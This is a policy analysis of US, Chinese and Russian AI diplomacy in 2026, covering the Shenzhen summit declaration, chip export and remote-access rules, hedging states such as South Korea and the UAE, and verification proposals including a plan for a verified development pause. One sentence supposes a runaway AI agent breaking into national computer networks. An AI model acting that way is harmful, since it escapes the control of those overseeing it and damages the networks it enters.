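The result was a four-point declaration, which Xinhua published in full in *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The three governments committed to reforming the United Nations and said they planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum. They objected to what they regard as overreach by the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks.

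There was no timetable for that dialogue and no mention of negotiations to reduce arsenals, which Trump had wanted. Putin acknowledged the declaration was unambitious and nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On relations with Washington, he said agreements that are hard to implement are better than none, as the Greek edition of HuffPost reported in *Πούτιν μετά την τριμερή της Σενζέν*.

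The declaration does not mention AI. In his opening remarks, printed in Romanian in Gândul's *Declarația integrală a lui Vladimir Putin la întâlnirea trilaterală de la Shenzhen*, Putin named terrorism and organised crime among the threats the three countries shared, but not AI. Afterwards he told reporters that the leaders had discussed the dangers of AI. He said everyone had broadly agreed that some uses of AI needed attention so that they did not threaten security, according to a report by the Russian news agency Prime, *Лидеры России, Китая и США договорились о безопасности использования ИИ* (2026).

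That headline refers to an agreement on the safe use of AI, which is more than Putin described. He did not name the uses or say what any government would do about them. Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper, carried the same remark from the same press conference, so it is not independent evidence. A week later Putin told a conference in Moscow that AI cooperation had been a focus in Shenzhen, but as Prime quotes him, he was talking about the wider APEC summit and uses such as social services.

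Trump's own comments on AI were about his separate conversation with Xi. AI probably also came up at the three-way meeting, but the meeting produced no known three-way commitment on it.

Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism for all three powers, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, but the declaration did not adopt the idea. It could matter for AI because a runaway AI agent could break into Russian networks as easily as Chinese ones, and the incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not reach Moscow.

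### Who is the pivot now?

China fits this case best. It is negotiating with Washington over trade, chips and AI while remaining Russia's most important partner. In May 2026 Xi received Putin only days after Trump's visit to Beijing, and the two signed more than 20 agreements, including a statement on strengthening their partnership (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Putin and Xi Jinping hold warm meeting in Beijing days after Trump visit*, 2026).

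Researchers on strategic triangles use the term "binding" for a state's efforts to keep a partner close in this way with a third power in mind. According to Thumpston's *US-EU economic binding within a strategic triangle with China*, the rewards that bind a partner can include closer security cooperation, and the pressures can include exclusive arrangements that limit its dealings with others. China rewards Russia mainly with trade and finance that Western sanctions have cut off elsewhere, and Russia's dependence on them also puts pressure on it to stay close.

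China's position is less comfortable than the pivot's in Dittmer's romantic triangle, because the United States and Russia are not firm enemies. Trump calls Putin a friend and has rejected new sanctions on Russia. If relations between Washington and Moscow kept improving, the triangle would move towards the *ménage à trois*, in which all three powers are on good terms and China could no longer benefit from hostility between the other two. The war in Ukraine is still an obstacle to that shift.

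### The case for drawing Russia away from China

Some American strategists want to repeat Nixon's move in reverse, by improving relations with Russia, now the weaker power, to isolate China, the stronger one. The idea has some logic. Russia's economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, so in Crawford's terms Russia is a lesser threat that a defender might neutralise to concentrate on a greater one. Russia might also want to depend less heavily on a single partner.

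The policy might leave Beijing worse off even if its partnership with Moscow survived. Suppose China and Russia create a surplus of 10 together, and China has an alternative worth 4 while Russia has none. If each gets the value of its alternative and they split the rest equally, China gets 7 and Russia 3. If Washington then offered Russia an alternative also worth 4, each would get 5. China's loss would be Russia's gain, and the United States would still have to make its offer believable.

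The comparison with 1971 is weak on the most important point, the relationship between the two rivals. China and the Soviet Union had recently fought each other, while Xi and Putin have been drawing closer for years. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* describes their ties as stronger than Trump's with either man, and China's economic support for Russia since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a financial lifeline. To pull Russia away, Washington would have to replace much of that support or persuade Putin that he no longer needed it.

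Putin would also have to believe the American offer. Trump's party lost control of Congress in November and another president will take office in January 2029, so a promise to lift sanctions for good is doubtful for the same reason as a promise to keep selling chips. If Putin broke with Beijing in return for such a promise, he could lose his main partner and then see the sanctions return.

The attempt creates problems for American allies. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, reports that the meeting made them nervous, partly because they feared Trump would strengthen Putin and Xi. European governments met in Berlin the same day to show support for Ukraine. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that "a Yalta format will not bring peace", referring to the 1945 conference where the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed the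 future of Europe.

A dispute with Europe matters for AI because ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, is Dutch. If a concession to Moscow made European governments less willing to enforce controls on China, Washington could lose more in the AI competition than it gained. Rivals can also exploit such disputes. *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022) summarises a 2022 report by the US research organisation CNA on Chinese and Russian efforts to weaken American alliances.

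Defenders of the policy can reply that it needs only a modest success. Russia would not have to turn against China, just as Spain did not have to join Britain. It might be enough if Moscow kept out of a crisis over Taiwan or refused to help China evade a limit on AI. Yin and Papa similarly argue for a broader range of options in *Designing Wedge Strategies*, which examines American policy since the invasion of Ukraine, but they stress that such strategies are hard to design. A narrower aim would require smaller concessions from Washington. But Washington would still struggle to confirm that Moscow was keeping its side of the deal, because a promise to stay out of a future crisis cannot be checked until the crisis comes.

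So far Putin has made the clearest gains. Jonathan Eyal of RUSI, a British think tank, thought the summit had made Putin more credible and less of an outcast, while Trump got only "a photo opportunity he didn't need" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit*, 2026). Nothing made public suggests that Putin gave up any cooperation with China in exchange.

### What can Russia offer in frontier AI?

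According to one criterion that Thumpston takes from Dittmer's later work, a state belongs in a strategic triangle only if its move from one side to the other would critically shift the balance. Russia, with more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, meets that criterion in nuclear strategy but not in frontier AI.

By Segal's estimates for May 2025, the United States and China together had about 90 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 per cent. Even if Russia had a tenth of that remainder, moving all of it from one side to the other would shift only 1 per cent of the world's total.

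Putin, by contrast, claimed in Shenzhen that Russia had "global advantages" in AI and leading companies active in many countries, according to Prime. The newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda quoted him as calling Russia a good partner for countries that want to develop AI, which he said was nearly all of them. He gave no figures for Russian chips or models in these remarks.

Putin's better argument concerns energy. Moskva 24's *Путин: у России есть электроэнергия для развития ИИ* reports him saying that Russia has the electricity AI needs and world-class reserves of oil, gas and coal. Euronews' *Putin welcomed by dancing robot* (2025) reports that a year earlier he announced plans for 38 nuclear power units in less than two decades and called new data centres, and compact nuclear plants to power them, a priority.

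A country needs advanced chips as well as electricity to be important in frontier AI. At the earlier rate of 10 megawatts for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, one 1,000-megawatt reactor could run about a million of them. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $30 billion. Russia cannot make comparable chips, and American rules forbid companies from selling them to Russia. China has trouble getting enough advanced chips for itself.

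Russia could still become useful as a host for foreign data centres, which its power stations could supply if Washington allowed chips into the country or Beijing had some to spare. Russia's own policy would limit the benefit, because Putin wants Russian specialists to train and fully control the country's models at every stage. He has less to offer a foreign partner if he insists on that control in shared projects too.

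Moscow can more readily offer restraint. It could promise not to steal model weights from American or Chinese laboratories, not to use AI in attacks on power grids, or not to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The last promise would matter a great deal, since the 2024 pledge by Biden and Xi did not cover Russia's arsenal. But outsiders cannot check most of these promises, so Washington and Beijing should be reluctant to trade anything as tangible as chips for them.

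Russia has a strong claim to take part in talks on nuclear command, military AI and cyberattacks, but the United States and China could agree without Russia on most of what matters in limiting the size of training runs.

### What China gains by keeping Moscow close

For China, closer ties with Russia are a poor alternative to a deal with Washington because Russia cannot supply the chips that American companies make or lift American tariffs. If China could fall back on Russian ties worth only 1, its share of the surplus from its AI talks with Washington would rise from 5 to 5.5. China's own chip industry is a much better alternative, and the weak demand for H200s suggests that Beijing is relying on it.

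Moscow is more valuable to Beijing outside the AI talks than in them. Russia sells China oil and gas, supports it at the United Nations and shares a long border that China no longer has to defend as it did in 1969. China gets these benefits whether or not an AI deal succeeds, so by the earlier reasoning they do little to improve the deal's terms. But they reduce the harm a breakdown with Washington could cause, for example if new US restrictions followed the end of the trade truce on 10 January.

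China also has reasons to deal with Washington. Each month without new chip controls or higher tariffs gives its companies time to develop domestic alternatives. Talks may also discourage the United States from forming a tighter coalition against it. Washington, too, has an interest in avoiding a single hostile bloc. It can hardly demand that Xi abandon Putin while Trump is courting Putin himself.

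China can lose if either partner starts to doubt it. Closer cooperation with Russia gives American hawks an argument for stricter controls, and an AI agreement with the United States could limit what China shares with Russia. If Beijing promised not to pass its best models to other governments, for instance, it could not pass them to Moscow. The agreement could then divide China and Russia even if neither Beijing nor Washington had intended it.

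### Promises that the third power cannot see

On 19 November Xi and Putin could both hear what Trump said in the three-way meeting, but neither could hear what he said to the other alone. Neither government published a full record. Putin has only American statements as direct evidence of what the Shenzhen understanding on military AI contains, and no direct evidence of whether Trump and Xi agreed on anything else.

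When a third power, C, cannot see what A and B have promised each other, it may suspect a promise that would harm it. Suppose C thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A has secretly promised B something that would make C lose 10. C would then give up as much as 3 for full protection. If C protects itself by withholding cooperation worth 3 to A, A loses more than the 2 it gained by having an alternative to B. This can happen even if A made no secret promise.

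A denial from A will not help much, because A would deny a secret promise whether or not it had made one. A could publish the text of the deal, which would put on record what the signatories admit to, but this would not prove that they had made no secret promises as well. Kissinger's briefings to Chinese officials had the same limit, since Beijing could not know what he had left out.

A pivot also has to convince its two rivals of different things. B must believe that A could turn to the third power, or that alternative will add nothing to A's share. The third power must believe that A will not betray it to B. Public displays of friendship make the first claim more convincing, but they can make the second less convincing because both rivals see them. If A keeps its ties quiet to avoid offending anyone, B may value an alternative worth 4 at only 2, or ignore it.

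Private assurances can also conflict. An American president might tell Xi that Washington will not help Russia obtain advanced chips, and tell Putin that it may ease technology sanctions. Each leader would value his assurance less if he suspected what the other had been told. If Xi and Putin told each other what they had heard, both could stop believing the president even where he had been honest.

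### Limits that do not bind a third state

An agreement between two states leaves a third free to continue. China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so Beijing says those two must make substantial cuts before it will accept limits. Washington wants any successor to New START to include China. Neither government wants to accept limits that would let another power gain on it.

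Gan's payoffs can be used to calculate how a third state affects an AI pause between the United States and China. If both pause, each gets 2.5. A 20 per cent chance that a third state overtakes both during the pause, leaving each with the 0.6 it would get if a rival advanced alone, would lower the expected value of pausing to 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 2.12. If a state that keeps developing can stay ahead of the third state, it still gets 3.2 from a successful breakout, and the chance of timely detection needed to deter a breakout rises from 32 to 49 per cent.

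With Russia's present compute, the risk would be much smaller. At a 2 per cent chance of being overtaken, pausing would be worth 2.46 and the required chance of detection would be about 34 per cent, close to the original figure. The third state matters only if it can grow quickly or if one of the signatories helps it.

That second possibility is more serious in Russia's case. China could stay within a limit at home while placing chips in Russian data centres, or give Russia a model that it had promised not to develop further. Inspectors in China would find nothing missing if the chips had never been there. American intelligence could look for large sites in Russia but would then have to establish who was using them. A limit would therefore need to cover work that a state's companies do abroad and help that the state gives to others.

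Washington and Beijing could also reserve the right to resume development if a third state passed an agreed threshold, so that neither would have to hold back while another country caught up. But this clause would give each a new excuse for leaving the deal. A government that wanted to race could claim to have secret intelligence about a Russian project, and its rival might be unable to check the claim. The two could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what evidence would count, though neither could demand that Moscow let inspectors in to collect it.

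## How do states between the two powers change the bargain?

A deal between Washington and Beijing would depend partly on governments that are not part of it. The Netherlands can refuse to sell machines that China needs to make advanced chips. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates can house chips for a company that is not allowed to buy them. A few countries have good enough relations with both powers that they might help each check on the other.

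### The Dutch machines

The United States cannot keep China from making advanced chips just by restricting American companies, because only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's permission to ship one to China lapse in 2019. ASML's older machines can also make fairly advanced chips, though less efficiently. When Washington tightened its own controls in October 2022, the Dutch did not require a licence to export these older machines. They began requiring one for the better models in September 2023, and in the meantime ASML's sales to China rose sharply.

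The Dutch are not entirely free to refuse American requests to restrict ASML's sales to China. ASML's machines contain American parts, which Washington has used to claim authority over some of the company's sales. But cooperation is expensive, since China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Beijing can also retaliate. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government issued an order allowing it to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and China stopped exports from the company's Chinese factory. Carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended the order in November.

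Washington cannot offer Beijing everything it might want, because other states control some of it. If China asked for lithography machines in return for a limit on training, the United States could drop its objections, but the Dutch government would have to issue the licences. Even if the United States promised no new controls, the Dutch could still add their own. And Washington will find it harder to ask the Netherlands for further sacrifices while it offers H200 chips to China.

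### The chips that China could rent

A host country can weaken an export control without breaking any rule. In October 2023 the United States barred companies from exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not say whether renting out computing time counted. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that a company selling computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the export rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In May 2025 the department warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of forbidden military uses, but it did not impose a general licence requirement on renting, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

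Data centres grew quickly in the countries near China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed the list of importers of America's most advanced AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast transcript from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and other Chinese companies. At the rate given earlier, 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, three gigawatts would power about three million H100s, although Patel did not say how much of the capacity held AI chips.

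The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 was meant to close this gap. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows it will supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already serving such companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect on 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A second requirement covers nearly all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which the bureau thinks chips are likely to be diverted to China. Companies with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter files reports.

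"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits it handles in each calculation. That is about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. At the rate assumed earlier, that many chips would need about 39 days for a training run of 10²⁴ calculations and more than a year for one of 10²⁵. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several pooled together, so ten unconnected sites could each rent out 750 chips without passing it. Those chips would be of little use for one large training run, but they could run finished models for customers.

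Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule requires exporters to ask each data centre who its customers are and who controls them. If the centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. An honest data centre that refuses to answer to protect its clients' secrets therefore gets the same treatment as one that is hiding a Chinese client. The rule also covers a customer from a permitted country that trains models on a Chinese company's behalf.

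Chinese companies may still rent chips for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or videos to users. This exemption is especially hard to police because the same chips could train a language model, and the required report is only another promise about how the chips will be used.

The rule also might not survive a legal challenge. The bureau claims that the 2023 wording already covered data centres whose main remote user was a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past deals "contestable". WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because the bureau thought it needed the legislation. A host government that expects a court to strike down the rule has less reason to change its own laws.

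### How renting affects the talks

Rented compute was part of China's outside option. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an agreement with Washington would create a surplus of 10. If renting abroad is worth 4 to China when talks fail, China can expect 7 from the agreement. If the new rule reduces the value of renting to 1, China's share falls to 5.5 and the American share rises from 3 to 4.5.

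The timing fits this logic, whether or not anyone planned it. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen three days after the bureau released the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department therefore helped write the restriction while he was leading the AI talks with China. WilmerHale has another explanation for the press release's unusual wording, that the administration was divided over whether to issue the rule.

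Trump could offer to relax the rule in exchange for a Chinese promise, since the bureau decides licence applications case by case. He would probably meet resistance in Congress. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

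Overseas data centres can also make a limit on AI easier to monitor. The United States has a better chance of seeing customer records and power bills in Malaysia than in China. If the rule drives Chinese companies to use Chinese chips at home, Washington will lose this way of monitoring their work. The limit would have to cover work done abroad, though, including by American companies that rent chips in the Gulf, just as it would have to cover Chinese chips in Russian data centres.

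### What did the UAE promise for its chips?

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE signed a framework on AI cooperation. Washington approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced chips, and the UAE committed to making matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. The UAE also committed to preventing the diversion and misuse of American technology. Washington can count the investments, but it will find it much harder to learn whether someone in Abu Dhabi has let a Chinese partner use the chips for a week.

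According to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*, American export rules had for years treated the UAE as a serious diversion risk, even though it was a close security partner. Because chips for the UAE needed licences, Washington had a say in which other partners Emirati companies could have. G42, the country's leading AI company, announced in late 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April.

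In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of countries that get favourable treatment. Much of its explanation had little to do with chips. Khaleej Times' *US loosens export controls of some military items, AI chips* (2026) reports that the department cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its proxies and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. These ties are a reason to believe the UAE's promise, because the UAE could lose a lot if Washington caught it cheating, but they do not show that the UAE has kept the promise.

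Even then, Washington did not trust the whole country. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that chips still need a licence unless the recipient is on an approved list. The list includes UAE government agencies, eight American companies with their subsidiaries, and G42 and its cloud company, Core42. Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To stay on the list, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply again, in which case the Commerce Department will consider their record and their ability to comply. Other Emirati companies can also apply, through a process that National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls undefined.

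The expiry date, like the quarterly batches of licences described earlier, limits how many chips a company can collect before Washington decides again. But a clean record will be weak evidence of compliance if breaches are hard to detect.

In Southeast Asia, Washington responded to its doubts with the November licence requirement. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that officials will judge applications partly by how effective the host country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further limits on chips. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures would help to expose a large undeclared cluster,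 but they would not show who is renting it.

### When does hedging pay?

Hedging means keeping useful ties with two rival powers to avoid depending on either. It benefits a state when both powers value its cooperation, neither can easily replace it, and neither demands exclusivity. If Washington could buy the same goods elsewhere at little extra cost, it could tell the state to choose a side. A state that has already promised exclusivity to one power can no longer offer its cooperation to the other.

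South Korea meets the first two conditions well. It makes more than 60 per cent of the world's memory chips, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026), and more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. It is also an American ally. When Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2022 and 2023, South Korea obtained exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China without a separate licence for each shipment. Tran argues that this gave the companies time to rearrange their investments before they had to commit to one side.

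The third condition is less secure, because the US government can change how much Chinese business it tolerates. In August 2025 it announced that the South Korean exemptions would end that December, then replaced them with annual approvals. South Korea kept its access to both powers, but that access became less certain.

A state that hedges between the two powers has to offer more when it must promise that one power's technology will not reach the other. Suppose a state gains 6 from American chips and 3 from business with China. The United States gains 3 by supplying the chips but would lose 10 if China's army used them. If the United States puts the chance of that at 40 per cent, its expected loss is 4, which exceeds its gain by 1. It will supply the chips only if the state adds something worth at least 1 to it, such as investment or access for inspectors.

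| Washington's estimate of the chance of a leak | Extra payment it needs | What the state keeps if it hedges | What it keeps if it drops China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent or less | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 40 per cent | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 60 per cent | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 70 per cent | 4 | 5 | 6 |

If Washington puts the chance of a leak above 60 per cent, the state does better to give up its Chinese business, as G42 did, provided that doing so lowers the estimate to 30 per cent or less. An honest state loses as much as one that plans to leak the technology, because Washington cannot tell them apart. If inspection lowered Washington's estimate from 50 to 30 per cent, an honest state would lose 2 less. But Chinese customers may leave if American inspectors can see their work, so inspection could also reduce the value of the state's Chinese business, which is 3.

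### The risk of a single supplier

A state that breaks with one power to satisfy the other becomes easier to cut off. Users can immediately lose access to a model that runs on someone else's computers. In June 2026, a suspension stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models. Foreign nationals include citizens of allied countries, so alignment with Washington does not protect a state from this kind of restriction.

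An alternative supplier is useful as insurance even if a state rarely needs it. Suppose American models are worth 6 units a year to a country, and there is a 20 per cent chance of losing access to them for the year. The expected value is 4.8 without a substitute and 5.4 with a substitute worth 3. The country should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.6 a year to keep the substitute available, or more if its hospitals or armed forces could not function without AI.

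A state can also build its own substitute instead of turning to China. South Korea is supporting domestic models from companies such as LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, and Tran reports plans for a national growth fund of 100 trillion won. Domestic models reduce the risk of losing access without making Washington suspect that technology will reach China. But they are expensive, and a country that trains them on American chips still depends on the United States for the next generation of chips.

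### Could a third state inspect or mediate?

Tran goes further, arguing that states in the middle can gain influence when the great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments. A country that both sides trust could certify systems, audit companies and translate between different sets of rules. Tran's examples are Singapore, which has published and updated a framework for responsible AI since 2019, and India, which used its 2023 G20 presidency to shift the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

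Singapore's framework gave companies a template, and India's presidency influenced the language of later talks, but neither country certified to Washington that Beijing was keeping a promise, or to Beijing that Washington was. Tran is also writing mainly about models whose reasoning nobody can fully explain. An auditor can check that a company tested such a model properly and still not know whether the company's government has a hidden data centre.

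Later events have weakened two of the examples. Tran counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule as partial protection against export controls. But the bureau says it never enforced the rule, which it formally rescinded in November 2026. Singapore's reputation for good governance did not keep it off the list of five countries with a high risk of diversion. Washington may trust Singapore's AI testing standards but still doubt its control over chips.

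Tran acknowledges that three cases are only a start and does not claim a full causal theory or a direct link between a country's position and its influence. All three countries have had some success in dealing with both powers, so judging how often the strategy works would require cases of states that tried to hedge and lost.

An imperfect third-party inspector could still be useful. In the earlier example, a state needed to be 40 per cent sure that its rival would comply before it issued chip licences, but it was only 30 per cent sure. Suppose an inspector always clears an honest rival and catches at least 36 per cent of cheats. A clean report would then raise the state's confidence to at least 40 per cent. But if the inspector cleared everyone because its government feared losing trade with China, a clean report would leave the state's confidence at 30 per cent.

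An inspector from a third country might also ease the conflict between openness and security, because it could tell Washington whether a Chinese site had complied without revealing what else it saw. Beijing would have to trust the inspector not to pass its other findings to American intelligence, and South Korea, as an American ally, would struggle to earn that trust. India has good standing among developing countries, but it works with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, a security partnership that Beijing distrusts.

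Mediators could begin with tasks that expose fewer secrets. Singapore could host talks between American and Chinese technical staff on what should trigger an incident warning, or keep a dated copy of each warning so that neither government could later deny having received it. Keeping these copies would not require visiting a data centre.

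## Should governments make AI deals they cannot verify?

Even with help from third countries, Washington and Beijing would have to take many AI promises on trust or do without them. Some American analysts would concede almost nothing until China has a stronger reason to comply. Others would make small deals now or prepare ways to verify much larger ones. Beijing says it wants to cooperate, but it objects to the chip controls that many of these plans would keep.

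### Keep the lead and concede little

Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead over China, as Kumari (2026) explains in *AI slow down*. His administration still talks to Beijing. The Straits Times reported that Bessent, in his speech of 10 November, said the two countries had to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". The administration is therefore willing to discuss testing and incidents while it competes. It has not offered to limit American development, unless Trump's undefined "joint guardrails" turn out to include a limit.

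Chris McGuire makes a fuller case for this approach in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council and was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia in Trump's first term. He writes that China is only eight months behind the United States and believes it can catch up, so it will refuse any limit that would prevent that. He thinks that even if China signed such a limit, the deal would be "impossible to verify" and China would probably break it.

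McGuire would have the United States limit talks with Beijing to safety and close every gap in its export controls until the American lead reached 18 or 24 months. He expects that Beijing would then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits on its own. He also expects Beijing would comply, because superior American systems could detect a breach and Washington could punish it.

But a United States with a two-year lead would have less reason to accept limits, and McGuire concedes that China would have little leverage. In the SALT talks, Washington was reluctant to give up missiles with multiple warheads while it was ahead. China would also have to trust a much stronger rival to keep its side of the deal. By Powell's reasoning, a state that expects to fall behind may prefer to act before that happens. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the winner-takes-all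 thinking common in Washington makes conflict more likely, possibly over Taiwan.

The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) objects to the timing. If AI's hacking abilities double every four months, as McGuire says, neither government has time for a long diplomatic process. The closer the two countries are, the more each needs to know which uses of AI would cross the other's red lines.

McGuire thinks the alternatives to maximum pressure are worse. Washington could loosen its controls and hope that China behaved well, or it could wait for an AI disaster to change Beijing's mind. He points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months, the two governments had agreed to a hotline and a partial test ban. Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience. This history suggests that fear can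 make leaders negotiate, but the missile crisis frightened both governments, while maximum pressure is meant to frighten only Beijing.

### Make modest deals now

Supporters of a more active dialogue share some of McGuire's views. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that Washington should not ease chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises, and that a grand bargain is neither realistic nor desirable. But Singer expects more from narrow talks than McGuire does, because China has begun to take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for such risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

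Singer would begin by sharing testing methods, such as how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave. Neither side would reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data from models, or specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger. Sharing a method is more like handing over a product than making a promise, because an American laboratory can try out a Chinese test and keep using it if it works, whatever Chinese laboratories do.

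Another modest deal would require companies that make custom DNA to compare each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is, which not all of them do now. China has about 34 per cent of these companies, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so customers could get around a purely American rule by ordering there. ChinaTalk calls screening "narrow, relatively verifiable" and notes that it would place little burden on AI developers. Each government could also check some of the other country's companies by placing test orders, though a single company that did not screen could still supply dangerous DNA.

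Human control of weapons is a harder subject for a modest deal. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested official talks on military AI that would build on the 2024 nuclear pledge. McGuire calls nuclear weapons "a class of one" because he sees no other military capability where both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. If the Shenzhen understanding is as broad as Bessent described, it could prove McGuire wrong, or it could be an example of how easily governments make promises that nobody can check.

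A modest deal has little downside only if the two governments do not rely on it too much. As with the chip licences discussed earlier, a state that relaxes its precautions needs more confidence that its rival will comply. If false confidence in a promise led American officials to watch China less closely, even a modest deal could be a bad one.

Sceptics also fear that China will use the talks to win concessions. McGuire and Singer recall that in Geneva in 2024 the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted to talk about export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a more sympathetic account, in which China's technology agencies took part too, though the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation. Beijing seemed to treat the talks partly as a way to stabilise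 relations, as it had earlier climate talks.

Sources disagree on whether that contact led to anything. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says the Geneva meeting produced the nuclear pledge six months later. Singer says it brought no meaningful progress, and Edelman gives much of the credit to unofficial talks. The only completed example of an official AI dialogue is therefore weak evidence that talking builds useful habits.

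Supporters can answer that the risk is small if Washington keeps chips off the agenda and continues its own intelligence work. Some would also use the dialogue to prepare for larger deals. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning US think tank, wanted governments to use the September talks to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. The Institute for Progress, another US think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI's capabilities and to prepare verification measures.

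### Build verification first, then limit development

The most detailed plan for a verified limit is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a US research group, published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Development continues until 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, then pauses until 2040 while researchers work on controlling more capable systems. Without the deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the scenario, so delaying the negotiations by about a year could make the plan useless.

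As Gan describes the plan, each government would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training would take place only in audited clusters, and research would be open to view, so that neither state would have to trust the other's word. A summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), gives the share of tracked chips as 98.5 per cent. According to the summary, the plan allows one or two years to develop the verification technology and assumes that a state would need about ten years to build up compute that nobody can track.

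The remaining 1.5 per cent would still matter, because it would amount to about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million frontier chips. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, they could perform 10²⁷ calculations in about three months, enough to exceed even the highest limit in the proposed treaties. They would be much less dangerous if scattered among many owners, but a government that meant to cheat would try to gather them. The world will also probably have far more chips by 2029.

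In online comments on the plan, one reader objected that researchers might find an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI could run on modest hardware. The reader wanted to restrict the exchange of research ideas as well as the use of large data centres. A co-author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if politicians came to support them. Another commenter warned that if the two governments kept the algorithm to themselves, each could run it without the other finding out.

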